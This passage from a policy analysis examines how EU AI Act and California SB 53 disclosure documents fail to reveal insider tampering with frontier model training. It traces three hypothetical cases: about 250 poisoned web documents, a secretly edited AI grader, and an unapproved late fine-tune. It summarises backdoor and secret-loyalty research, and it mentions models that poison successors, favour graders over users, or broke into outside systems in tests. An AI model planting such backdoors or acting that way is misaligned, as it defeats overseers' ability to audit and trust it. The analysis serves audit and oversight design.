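A request can produce only records that exist. Article 91 entitles the Commission to information, but it does not oblige a provider to log each restart or keep each version of a grader. The Code of Practice does not oblige signatories to keep such records either.

Suppose a company finishes training in March, deletes the logs in April to save storage, and receives a request for them in September. It can truthfully answer that it no longer has them, and the Commission would probably struggle to fine it for that, since no rule required it to keep the logs. But if the company deleted them after the request arrived, it would be failing to comply with the request.

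The missing logs would make the information obtained under Article 91 insufficient, which could give the Commission a ground for an evaluation. But without logs, old checkpoints or graders, the evaluators would mostly be testing the finished model, and such tests can't reliably reveal tampering.

A provider can create some evidence on request. It could calculate hashes of its stored datasets, for example, or ask its engineers to reconstruct a list of training runs. But a hash shows only what a dataset contained when the hash was calculated. If someone removed poisoned files after training, the hash would match a clean dataset that the provider never trained on.

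Providers must sign documents they submit digitally to the Commission with a qualified electronic signature, which EU law treats as equivalent to a handwritten one. If a company later produced a different version of a log it had submitted, the Commission could show that the log had changed. But the Commission could not tell from the signature whether an insider had rewritten the log before the company sent it.

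### Corrective measures and fines

If the European Commission finds a problem, *Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets it ask a provider to comply with its documentation and related duties under Articles 53 and 54, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about one.

Article 93 could lead to better records for future models. During a structured dialogue, a provider of a model with systemic risk may offer commitments to reduce that risk, and the Commission can make them binding. A company whose model turned out to have a backdoor might commit to sealing its training logs as it creates them and having two people approve every change to a grader. If the Commission made those commitments binding, the company would have a legal duty to keep records that neither the Act nor the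 Code requires. The Commission cannot force a provider to offer commitments, but a company facing a recall would have a strong reason to do so.

Before opening formal proceedings, the Commission can also order urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient at first sight. Interim measures could be valuable because tracing a backdoor to its source may take months. But a company that was the victim of a rogue engineer may not have infringed the Act.

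Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a large company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, hundreds of times SB 53's maximum penalty for a violation.

The Commission can fine a provider for infringing the Act, refusing access to a model, failing to carry out a requested measure, or ignoring a request for information or answering it falsely. In each case, the provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. A manager who hid a training run from the Commission would expose the company to a fine. If a lone engineer had hidden the run from everybody, the company could argue that it had answered with reasonable care. Fines therefore give companies more reason to tell the truth about what they know than to find out more.

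The Commission generally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. A request for information restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. Suppose a provider wrote a false description in 2026 and someone discovered a hidden backdoor in 2033. The provider would still have to keep the description if it had signed the Code, but the Commission might be too late to fine it. The Commission could argue that the infringement continued until the provider corrected the description, and that the five years started only then.

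### The first requests

According to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), the Commission sent its first requests to more than 30 companies on 24 August 2026 and described the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. The Commission did not name the companies, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that they were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

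Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had sent requests to some developers of the most advanced models but not to others, because it had already been in close contact with those others for months. The safety questions were mainly about how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, including by physically protecting their infrastructure. The Commission also asked how much access companies give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

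According to Borak, a Commission spokesman said the requests also concerned how companies train their models. Virkkunen's account suggests the requests were narrower than a demand for training records. She said the Commission had contacted companies that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Neither AFP nor Euractiv reported any request for logs, checkpoints or graders. Neither reported a deadline, although Article 91 requires every request to set one.

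The requests thus seem to have covered theft and copyright much more than tampering. This is understandable for a first round, because many companies had published little or nothing about their training data, and OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in July that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The questions on outside evaluators could still help an auditor, because the Commission may learn which companies give outsiders any access to their training.

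Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a simple request is the milder kind: a company may decline to answer it but can be fined for a misleading answer. The AI Act does not make this distinction, but the Commission may be following a similar approach. According to Euractiv, if a company does not answer the first request, the Commission can send a second, and only then would the company risk a fine for not answering.

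The European Commission's "first tool of choice" is a technical compliance dialogue, in which the AI Office talks to a provider's staff about the provider's practices. The Office may use its formal powers, such as formal requests, when these dialogues are not enough. A dialogue is probably quicker and friendlier, and engineers may explain more in a meeting than lawyers would put in a letter. However, the fine for false information appears to apply only to answers under Article 91, so a provider would risk less by answering evasively in a dialogue.

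### The people available to check

In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported 71 people across the two teams and about 40 more posts expected in 2027, though the EU still had to approve the budget for them. Most of the safety team has a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

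The compliance team has about one person for each of the more than 30 companies it has to question. That may be enough people to read the answers, but it is far too few to trace how even a handful of models were trained. Assigning a team of six to each of the 5 to 15 providers that the Safety and Security chapter was written for would take 30 to 90 people, and the upper figure is more than the Office's two teams combined. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told Soares that the Office should focus on the few providers with the most capable models.

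Tips could help a small team know where to look. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure reporting tool that the AI Office has opened for people who work with providers. An engineer who knew about an unlisted fine-tune could tell the Office which run to ask about, and the Office could then request information on it. Companies that build on a model have their own channel, so the bank whose chatbot kept recommending one company's products could report its suspicion there. That report would give the Office a reason to ask the provider for the grader's instructions, which the bank has no right to see.

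### California's attorney general

SB 53 lets California's attorney general sue a large developer, but it does not set up any inspections. It does not entitle state officials to test a model, read its source code, or request the records behind a framework, and it gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to check the reports it receives against a company's logs.

The attorney general can use subpoenas and lawsuits to obtain internal records that the developer never published, including training logs. California's general rules on state investigations allow the heads of state departments, including the attorney general, to subpoena documents and witnesses on matters within their authority. Once the attorney general has filed a lawsuit, the developer must also hand over relevant documents.

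The state would first need a legal reason to look, however. If a developer promised in its framework that two people would approve every change to a grader, the attorney general could demand the approval records to check whether it had kept that promise. If the framework did not mention graders, an edited grader would be much harder to link to a violation of SB 53. Article 91, by contrast, lets the European Commission check compliance without first suspecting a violation.

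In California too, the logs might be gone by the time an official asks for them, because SB 53 does not require developers to keep them.

### Assessors inside the companies

Assessors who work inside a company can watch training while it happens, before anyone deletes the records. Two developers let assessors in during the autumn of 2026. No law required them to, so the assessors' rights depend on what each company agreed to.

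*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access much like Anthropic's own staff's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

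Employee-like access could include training code, logs and conversations with the engineers who made a change, which would make it the most promising of these arrangements for checking process integrity. But employees have different permissions, and an ordinary researcher might not be able to see the approvals for a sensitive dataset. The comparison with bank examiners is also too generous to METR, which got its access from the company it examines rather than from the law.

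OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes evaluations of alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, comes closest to examining training. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it says six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, following models through training, evaluation and internal use. They will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors, whether training gives models an incentive to do so, and whether anyone could detect such attempts from a model's reasoning.

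An AI system that tampers with its successor is an insider, so this work addresses part of process integrity. Apollo Research had already argued for such work in September. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that a misaligned model might poison its successor long before release, and before outsiders who test only the final checkpoint have started. The pilot also builds on joint research with OpenAI, which found that models can increasingly put a grader's preferences above users' instructions as reinforcement learning continues. An insider who controlled the grader would have considerable influence over such a model.

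Apollo Research is looking for misbehaviour by models. Its stated questions don't cover an executive quietly having a grader edited, although its staff might come across the edit while studying what training rewards. They will also see only four months of work, so to attest to a whole training process they would have to rely on records of what happened before they arrived and after they left.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a narrower task. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, meant to establish how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). If the tests proved poor, outsiders would have less reason to trust a result that showed no problems. But the review concerns how OpenAI tests its models after training, so it would not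 show who changed what during training.

Critics say that OpenAI promised outside researchers more access than its pilot gives them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but agreed that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. He accepted that the terms might satisfy the White House Accord, a separate set of commitments.

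Apollo Research negotiated a term with OpenAI that lets it publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Such a term would be useful in any audit. If OpenAI refused to show Apollo's staff a training run, they could presumably say so, and readers would know that the conclusions did not cover it. Without that right, readers could mistake a report on the runs Apollo did see for a report on all of them.

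Embedded assessors could be good candidates for the Commission's evaluations, because they know how training works inside a frontier company. But when the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with the provider, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. METR, for example, now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the Commission would have to weigh those ties even if it wanted METR to examine a third company. Such contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert.

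## Three cases of tampering traced through the documents

Suppose a developer complies with every rule described so far. It has signed the whole EU Code and has more than $500 million in annual revenue. In September 2026 it releases a model with 300 billion parameters, trained on 60 trillion tokens using 1.4 × 10^26 operations. The model has systemic risk under the AI Act and counts as a frontier model under SB 53, so the developer has to write all five documents. It fills in every field carefully but adds little that the rules don't require, except for one strict rule in its SB 53 framework. These are the lines that matter most for tampering.

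| Document | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Public summary | More than 10 trillion tokens of text; "yes" to every kind of source; a list of the largest crawled domains; newest data from July 2026; AI feedback from the company's previous model |
| Documentation form | 6.0 × 10^13 tokens; 1.4 × 10^26 operations; three main training stages; graders reward accurate and impartial answers; a web address as evidence of authenticity |
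| Model Report | A short account of the training; a specification under which the model should give impartial advice; risk evaluations of the released version; a check of the training data that found no signs of tampering |
| SB 53 framework | Two people must approve any change to unreleased weights |
| SB 53 transparency report | Summaries of the risk assessments; a statement that the company followed its framework for this model |

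Suppose an insider tampers with the training. If this makes a statement in these documents false, an auditor with the right records could show that something is wrong, and someone may be liable for the false statement. Statements that remain true give a reader no clue to the tampering.

### A few hundred documents in the crawled data

Before pre-training starts, the insider slips 250 documents into the folder of crawled web pages to make the model misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears.

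Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, showed that 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

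Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a possible reason why this is wrong, based on a mathematical model of a single artificial neuron. Let π be the poisoned share of the data and α the strength that the trigger needs for the attack to work. Then

α ∝ π^(−1/2) if the neuron cannot learn new features, and α ∝ π^(−1/4) if it can.

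If the poisoned share of the data falls 10,000-fold, the trigger must be 100 times as strong for a neuron with fixed features, but only 10 times as strong for one that learns features. Large language models learn features, so adding clean data probably protects them less than one would expect.

Applying the figure of 250 to the imaginary company is still a large extrapolation. The company's dataset is about 230 times the size of the largest one that Souly and colleagues used. They also did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training), and producing gibberish is a much simpler behavior than serving someone's interests.

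Later results on whether backdoors survive post-training are mixed. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted documents in the pre-training data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then post-trained the models on clean data. When the planted documents made up 0.1% of the pre-training data, or about 500,000 documents, the largest model still showed the harmful behaviour on 92.7% of test prompts in one set-up and 10.5% in another. A prompt counted if any of 32 attempts succeeded. The researchers tried 2,500 documents only in the less effective set-up, where a single run gave 1.4%. Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the backdoor.

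The effect in these experiments grew with model size, but *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that larger models kept less of the effect after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The planted text in that study made models prefer one named entity over another. After tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%.

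So 250 documents may be too few to plant a lasting backdoor in a frontier model, but this makes little difference to the company's disclosures. Even if the insider needed 0.1% of the data, or 60 billion tokens, the token count in the documentation form would probably still round to 6.0 × 10^13.

The company doesn't have to change any of its five documents after the insider adds the files. The public summary gives the same size range and list of domains, and the documentation form still correctly describes how the company cleaned its data. The SB 53 framework and transparency report don't cover training data. The Model Report is still true because it says only that staff checked the data and found no signs of tampering. A statement that the data was free of tampering would now be false.

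The tampering could make a few answers in a different company's public summary false. If the insider wrote the documents and copied them into the folder, the company never crawled them, so they belong under "other sources". The imaginary company already answered "yes" there because it pays people to label data, but a company that had truthfully answered "no" would now be giving a false answer. The crawling dates could also become false if the insider wrote the documents after the crawl ended.

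The missing artifact is a manifest of the training files, with hashes, that an auditor could compare with the crawler's log. The log would show when and from where the crawler fetched each page, so 250 files without an entry would stand out. If the insider had instead put the files on a real website for the crawler to find, the log would look normal, and the auditor would have to rely on someone reading the files and noticing what they were for.

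An auditor who found the files would also need to know what other training data the company had mixed them with. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for users called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the fine-tuning data, the resulting model answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael.

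An auditor who tested suspicious files by training a small model on them alone could therefore wrongly conclude that they were harmless. These experiments used fine-tuning, and pre-training may work differently, but the results are a good reason to record the proportions of the data as well as the files.

### New instructions for an AI grader

The company uses its previous model to score answers during reinforcement learning. The insider adds a sentence to that model's grading instructions so that answers favouring one firm's products score slightly higher. The insider deletes the sentence after training.

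The public summary is still true because the previous model did provide the AI feedback. The numbers in the documentation form are also still correct, since the new model made as many attempts as before and the training program processed them the same way.

The company's statement in the documentation form that its graders "reward accurate and impartial answers" has become false, because for part of the training they did not. The *Model Documentation Form* requires a description of what the model "is designed to optimise for", so the company could have written instead that it designed its graders to reward impartial answers. That would still be true, because the design was impartial and the insider departed from it.

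The specification in the Model Report also remains true if the company's leaders don't know about the change. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* calls only for a description of how providers *intend* the model to operate, and the company does intend it to give impartial advice.

The SB 53 documents are still true if the company's rule covers only direct changes to the weights. If the rule also covers updates based on scores from an unapproved grader, the statement that the company followed its framework is false.

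To find the edit, an auditor would need every version of the instructions and a signed approval for each change. The latest version alone would look normal, because the insider restored the original wording. Regrading saved attempts under the approved instructions could also reveal the edit, but AI graders don't always give the same answer the same score, so the auditor would need a sample large enough to tell a small bias from chance.

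### A short fine-tuning run just before release

The company finishes its risk evaluations on 20 August. On 28 August, without telling anyone, an engineer fine-tunes the approved checkpoint for a few hours and replaces it with the altered version. The company releases the altered model on 1 September.

The number of examples the engineer needs depends on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 planted examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and backdoors became common from about 1,000. A secret loyalty seems to take many more. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) used about 60,000 conversations to instil one, whereas a simple backdoor took fewer than 900 examples with the same training method.

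Both amounts are tiny for the company. If each conversation had 1,000 tokens, fine-tuning once on 60,000 of them would take about 1.1 × 10^20 operations, less than a millionth of the compute listed in the documentation form.

A late change may also last longer than an early one. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training, which teaches a model to choose the better of two answers, switched off a backdoor from earlier fine-tuning. If the engineer's change is the last before release, no later training follows to weaken it.

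The documentation form could stay the same, because a run of a few hours would not change its numbers and is arguably not a main stage of training. The web address in the form leads to the altered model, just as it would have to the original.

The public summary might contain one false line. It gives July 2026 as the latest date the company obtained training data, but the engineer may have written the examples in August. If the engineer used older examples, that line would be true as well.

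The Model Report and the transparency report now contain a more important error, because they present risk evaluations of the released model when the company evaluated a different set of weights. Both reports are false even if the altered model would have passed every test.

The second false statement in the transparency report is that the company followed its framework. The framework required two people to approve any change to unreleased weights, and nobody approved this one.

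If the engineer had made the change before the evaluations, the company would have tested the altered weights and could have reported the results truthfully. The tests might well have missed the problem, as the auditors did in Lamerton and Roger's experiment.

The easiest way to expose the late run would be to compare the hash of the checkpoint that the evaluators tested with the hash of the file that the company released. If the hashes differed and no record of compression explained why, they would show that someone had changed the file, but not what the change did.

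To learn that, an auditor would want the engineer's training examples. When Lamerton and Roger had an AI model read samples of their training data, the model flagged planted conversations even when these made up only about 3% of the data, though subtler data could escape such a check. The bigger difficulty here is that no rule requires the company to keep the data from a training run it doesn't know about.

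### When an uninformative document becomes a false one

In the cases so far, the people writing the documents knew nothing about the tampering. The table shows which statements are false if the author is the insider or if the company's leaders ordered the change.

| Change | Author does not know | Author is the insider | Leadership ordered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted documents | None | None | None, unless the company gives false reasons for using the data |
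| Edited grader | What the graders reward | What the graders reward, unless the author words it vaguely | What the graders reward; how the company intends the model to behave |
| Late fine-tuning | Which version the company evaluated; that it followed its framework | The same statements | Which version the company evaluated; possibly how it intends the model to behave |

An honest author who doesn't know about the planted documents has written nothing false, so the company cannot be liable for a false statement. The Commission could still ask whether the company's protection against insiders was good enough. In the cases of the edited grader and the late fine-tuning, the author has unknowingly written something false. Any EU fine would then depend largely on whether the company should have noticed.

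California law treats the late fine-tuning differently. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) exempts false statements made in good faith, but not breaches of a company's own framework. The company might therefore avoid a penalty for writing that two people had approved every change, but still face one for failing to get those approvals. That penalty would presumably be smaller if a lone engineer had deceived the company.

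An insider who writes the documents has little to lie about. The engineer who planted the 250 files can fill in the whole public summary truthfully. The engineer who edited the grader can write "assess the quality of answers" instead of "reward accurate and impartial answers", which is also true and probably detailed enough for a form that requires only a general description. The author has to lie only about the late fine-tuning, and the people who write about risk evaluations probably work in another team.

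If the insider lies, the company and the regulator could disagree about whose knowledge counts. SB 53 does not specify whether the employee's or the company's good faith matters. The European Commission expects "providers" to ensure that the public summary is accurate and written in good faith, which suggests that the company's good faith matters. The company could reply that it was a victim too. A regulator could answer that the company was careless to let the same engineer change a grader and describe it without anyone checking the change or the description.

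Leaders who order the tampering have more freedom than a lone engineer. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a malicious model builder can poison a large part of the training data, or all of it, because the builder doesn't have to hide the data from anyone. But a large change is harder to leave out of the documents. If the leaders ordered a third of the fine-tuning data to be written to favour the company's owner, the dataset would be a key design choice. The company would then have to explain in the documentation form why it used the dataset, and would have to either admit the purpose or invent another one.

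Whether the specification is true also depends on who ordered the tampering. If an engineer secretly edits the grader, "The model should give impartial advice" is still a true statement of the company's intent. If the chief executive ordered the edit, the company arguably no longer intends the model to be impartial, which would make the statement false. The company would also struggle to deny that it acted intentionally.

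But if two executives sign off on the late fine-tuning, the company has followed its own rule, and the statement about the framework in its transparency report is true. SB 53's ban on false statements would probably not cover the false specification either, because quietly recommending the owner's products involves neither catastrophic risk nor the framework.

### After someone discovers the change

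Suppose the company finds the tampering six months later, before it has caused any harm. If the company then leaves in place a sentence it knows to be false, it can hardly claim good faith.

For the edited grader, the company would have to correct its documentation form and probably update its Model Report. Under the Code, an update can be triggered by a near miss, defined as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. An unused backdoor seems to qualify. The company would send the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it internally.

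The public summary would need no correction for the 250 planted documents, so a newspaper or researcher who relied on it might never hear about them.

If the tampering did cause serious harm, the Code would require an incident report, with a deadline that depends on the kind of harm.

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
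| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. Within 60 days of resolving the incident, the company must also send a final report that analyses the root cause. This is the first document in which it would have to trace the harm to its source, such as an edited grader or an undeclared run. But a company that has kept no old versions of the grader's instructions may truthfully report that it could not find the cause.

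### The artifacts and the documents side by side

The table shows the minimum each document must contain. "Identified" means the document singles out a particular artifact, for example by name or hash. "Counted" means it gives only a quantity, and "described in prose" means it gives a general account. The public summary names some datasets and web domains, but its entry for data files is "counted" because it does not identify individual files. A grader can be "identified" even though the summary gives only the model that did the grading, not what the developer told it to reward.

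A summary under California's AB 2013 would give the amount of data and describe how the developer cleaned it, but it would not cover the artifacts in the other rows.

| Artifact | Public summary | Documentation form | Model Report | SB 53 framework | SB 53 transparency report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data files | Counted, in broad ranges | Counted, to two significant figures | Described in prose | Absent | Absent |
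| Mixture | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Filtering code | Described in prose, for illegal content only | Described in prose | Described in prose, if it is a safety measure | Absent | Absent |
| Training code and settings | Absent | Described in prose | Described in prose | Absent | Absent |
| Reward models and graders | Identified, if they are general-purpose models on the market | Described in prose | Described in prose, through the intended behaviour only | Absent | Absent |
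| Environments | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Checkpoints | Absent | Absent | Described in prose, through their protection only | Described in prose, through their protection only | Absent |
| Change approvals | Absent | Absent | Described in prose, for the release decision only | Described in prose, for the release decision only | Absent |
| Release hash | Absent | Identified, if available | Absent | Absent | Absent |
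| **Who may see it** | Anyone | The AI Office and national authorities on request; companies building on the model get part | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | Anyone, after redactions | Anyone, after redactions |

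## Whether disclosure rules should carry audit evidence

None of the five documents has to identify a single training file, training environment or change approval. Lawmakers could change that, but they would be adding duties to rules written for other purposes. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. Hidden tampering with a frontier model is a serious risk.
2. An auditor needs records of individual artifacts to attest that nobody tampered.
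3. Some developers will not keep those records unless a law makes them.
4. Disclosure law is a suitable place for such a duty.

### The risk, the records and who keeps them

The evidence for the first premise comes mostly from experiments in which researchers planted backdoors and narrow loyalties in models much smaller than frontier models. These experiments show that tampering is possible, but not how often anyone tries it. The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2026), a trade association, opposed a California audit bill in a letter, arguing that accountability requirements should respond to identified risks. A sceptic could add that secret loyalties are still largely hypothetical.

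A lack of known cases is weak evidence that tampering is rare when tests on finished models cannot reliably find it. But the same argument could justify almost any precaution, so the concern about tampering needs other support. The records also have everyday uses. When a model behaves oddly, as Grok 4 did when it looked up Elon Musk's views, its developer needs the same logs to tell an accident from sabotage. A cheap duty therefore makes sense even if tampering is unlikely, but an expensive one needs stronger evidence.

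Auditors would still need records if they examined a company's controls instead of its artifacts, which is one possible objection to the second premise. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which makes large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, does call for a detailed assessment of their internal controls. But to check whether two people really approve every change to a grader, an auditor has to pick some changes and look for the signatures. Controls are also weakest against senior managers, who can override them. Good controls only reduce the number of records an auditor has to read.

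The third premise is plausible even though engineers already save code histories and checkpoints for their own use, and OpenAI and Anthropic invited outside assessors without any law requiring it. Engineers keep what helps them build the next model, and lawyers may want them to keep less. The law firm Cooley warned in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. The records behind those reports could be used the same way.

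The European Commission expected gaps in even the most basic records. Providers of models released before August 2025 may leave parts of the public summary blank if the information is unavailable or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, as long as they state and justify the gaps. A company that cannot reconstruct which datasets it used is unlikely to have kept every old version of its graders.

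### Keeping, showing and publishing

The fourth premise depends on which duty the law would impose on developers: keeping records, showing them to someone in confidence, or publishing them. The table applies each duty to the edited grader case, where an insider added a sentence to the grading instructions and deleted it after training.

| Duty | What the developer does | Effect on the edited grader | Main drawback |
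|---|---|---|---|
| Keep records | Saves every version of the instructions, with dates and approvals | The altered wording still exists when an official asks for it | Storage costs; opponents could use the records in court |
| Show them in confidence | Lets an auditor or official read every version | An auditor can find the edit without waiting for a complaint | Audit fees; risk of leaks |
| Publish them | Puts every version online | Anyone can find the edit | Rivals can copy the instructions, and later models could learn from them how to please the grader |

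The duty to keep records would achieve a lot by itself, because the Commission, and in some cases California's attorney general, can already demand records that exist. A company can now lawfully delete its training logs before anyone asks for them. If it had a duty to keep them, a company that told the Commission they were gone would be admitting that it had broken the law.

Of the eight requirements, this duty could supply most of the missing evidence for those on inputs, code and settings, feedback, lineage and authorisation. It would not give an independent auditor access to anything. It would also do little about the timing of records, because an insider could rewrite a log on the company's own servers. As a small addition, the developer could send the AI Office a hash of its records every week during training. The Office could then detect any later change without learning the records'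 contents, but it could not detect records that were already false when the developer computed the hash.

A company cannot deliberately keep records of a run it does not know about, such as the engineer's late fine-tuning. The law would therefore have to require automatic logging of every job that reads or writes the model's weights. If the law just required records of "the training process", the company would save only the logs of the runs it had planned.

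Keeping the training data is legally harder than keeping logs. EU data protection law limits how long companies may store personal data, and EU copyright law lets them keep copies made for text and data mining only as long as the mining requires. A voluntary promise to store every file for ten years could conflict with both. A statutory duty would provide a legal ground for storing the personal data, but lawmakers would still have to settle the copyright question. Developers could instead keep only hashes of the files. An auditor could then check whether a file was the one used in training, but could not replay a training step.

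### Trade secrets and the limits of a summary

Providers and rightsholders disagreed about trade secrets before the Commission finished the template for the public summary. The European AI Office's slide deck *Template for summary of training data* (January 2025) outlines both positions. Providers wanted a broad definition of trade secrets and opposed disclosing algorithms, individual works, specific methods of processing data and the precise composition of their datasets. They also warned that too much detail could create security vulnerabilities. Rightsholders and civil society groups wanted providers to disclose every work used in training and testing, and regulators to check compliance.

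The AI Office's principle was to disclose "the ingredients but not the secret recipe". This withholds details an auditor needs, because the recipe includes the data proportions, filters, code and graders, and an insider can do much of the damage by tampering with them.

The European Commission later explained that it had balanced the interests of everyone concerned because it must respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The template requires more specific details only where people need them to meaningfully exercise their rights under EU law. It also requires more detail about public datasets than about private ones, because public datasets contain no secrets.

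A published list of every training file would fail this test, because a newspaper can enforce its copyright without one. But the Commission designed the test for a public document. An auditor bound to secrecy is much less of a threat to a developer than a competitor is, so a confidential document could give far more detail and still protect trade secrets.

The word "summary" in Article 53(1)(d) is a separate obstacle. The Commission thinks the article does not permit requiring details of specific works. If each document had 1,000 tokens, the imaginary company with 60 trillion training tokens would have a manifest of 60 billion entries, and a court seems unlikely to call that a summary.

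The template could require more detail than it does now. In January 2025, the European AI Office proposed that providers give the actual amount of data, the amount from each kind of source, and the names of private datasets that made up more than 5% of their category. An auditor could compare those figures with the provider's logs, source by source.

The obstacle to including audit evidence in the documentation form is that the AI Office may ask only for what is "strictly necessary" for its tasks. File-level records would probably fail that test in a routine check but could pass it if the Office were tracing a known backdoor. The test applies only to the Office's requests and doesn't affect what a provider keeps.

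### Attackers, cost and box-ticking

Detailed records could help an attacker. Someone who knew which websites a company crawls, when it crawls them and what its filters let through would know where to plant poisoned pages. An attacker could also use a list of the people who approve changes to choose whom to bribe. These are good reasons not to publish the records. They also count against sending full copies to a regulator, whose servers would then hold the secrets of every leading developer. The Illinois General Assembly found a reasonable compromise for its audits by allowing a developer to restrict copying and note-taking and to require auditors to read material on its premises.

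If a developer published a hash of every training file, a publisher could hash its own articles and look for matches, at least among files the developer had not altered. Rightsholders might like this, but developers would see it as equivalent to work-by-work disclosure. A single hash of the whole list would not allow such a search.

The cost depends on which records the law covers. A common type of hash takes up 32 bytes, so hashes for 60 billion documents would need about 1.9 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. A checkpoint of the imaginary company's 300-billion-parameter model would take up roughly 4 terabytes, at about 14 bytes per parameter including the optimiser state, and a thousand checkpoints would take up about 4 petabytes. Storing them would cost little compared with training a frontier model.

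Sealing a record at every update adds much more overhead, making training up to 19% longer in Liu and Sharma's tests. A 100-day run could take 119 days, which most developers would resist. Lawmakers could avoid most of this delay by starting with manifests, code and grader versions, and signed approvals.

Box-ticking is a more serious problem. Some providers already give readers almost no information in the public summary. Anthropic, for example, stated that its data includes domains ending in .com. A developer could similarly log everything and never look at the logs. The logs would still help after someone noticed a problem, but they would not prevent one.

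Audits can become a formality too. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which risk their reputations when they approve a company's books. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's. The comparison is less reassuring than the advocacy group intends, because that risk did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving the books.

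### Whether audits belong somewhere else

Someone could accept the first three premises and still want to keep audits out of disclosure law. BSA prefers risk management programmes and impact assessments, which companies carry out themselves, and wants governments to build on international standards. An impact assessment might improve a company's safeguards, but it is still the developer's own account, so an insider who misled the people writing it would remain hidden.

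Contracts can give outsiders real access, as the agreements with METR and Apollo Research show, but only if the developer agrees. A government that buys a model for its army could probably insist on seeing training records, but the bank whose chatbot keeps recommending one company's products probably could not.

Standards would be useful under any system, because auditors need agreed criteria, such as what a manifest must contain. BSA points out that one international committee has already published more than 20 standards on AI. But companies can ignore a standard until a law or a contract makes them follow it.

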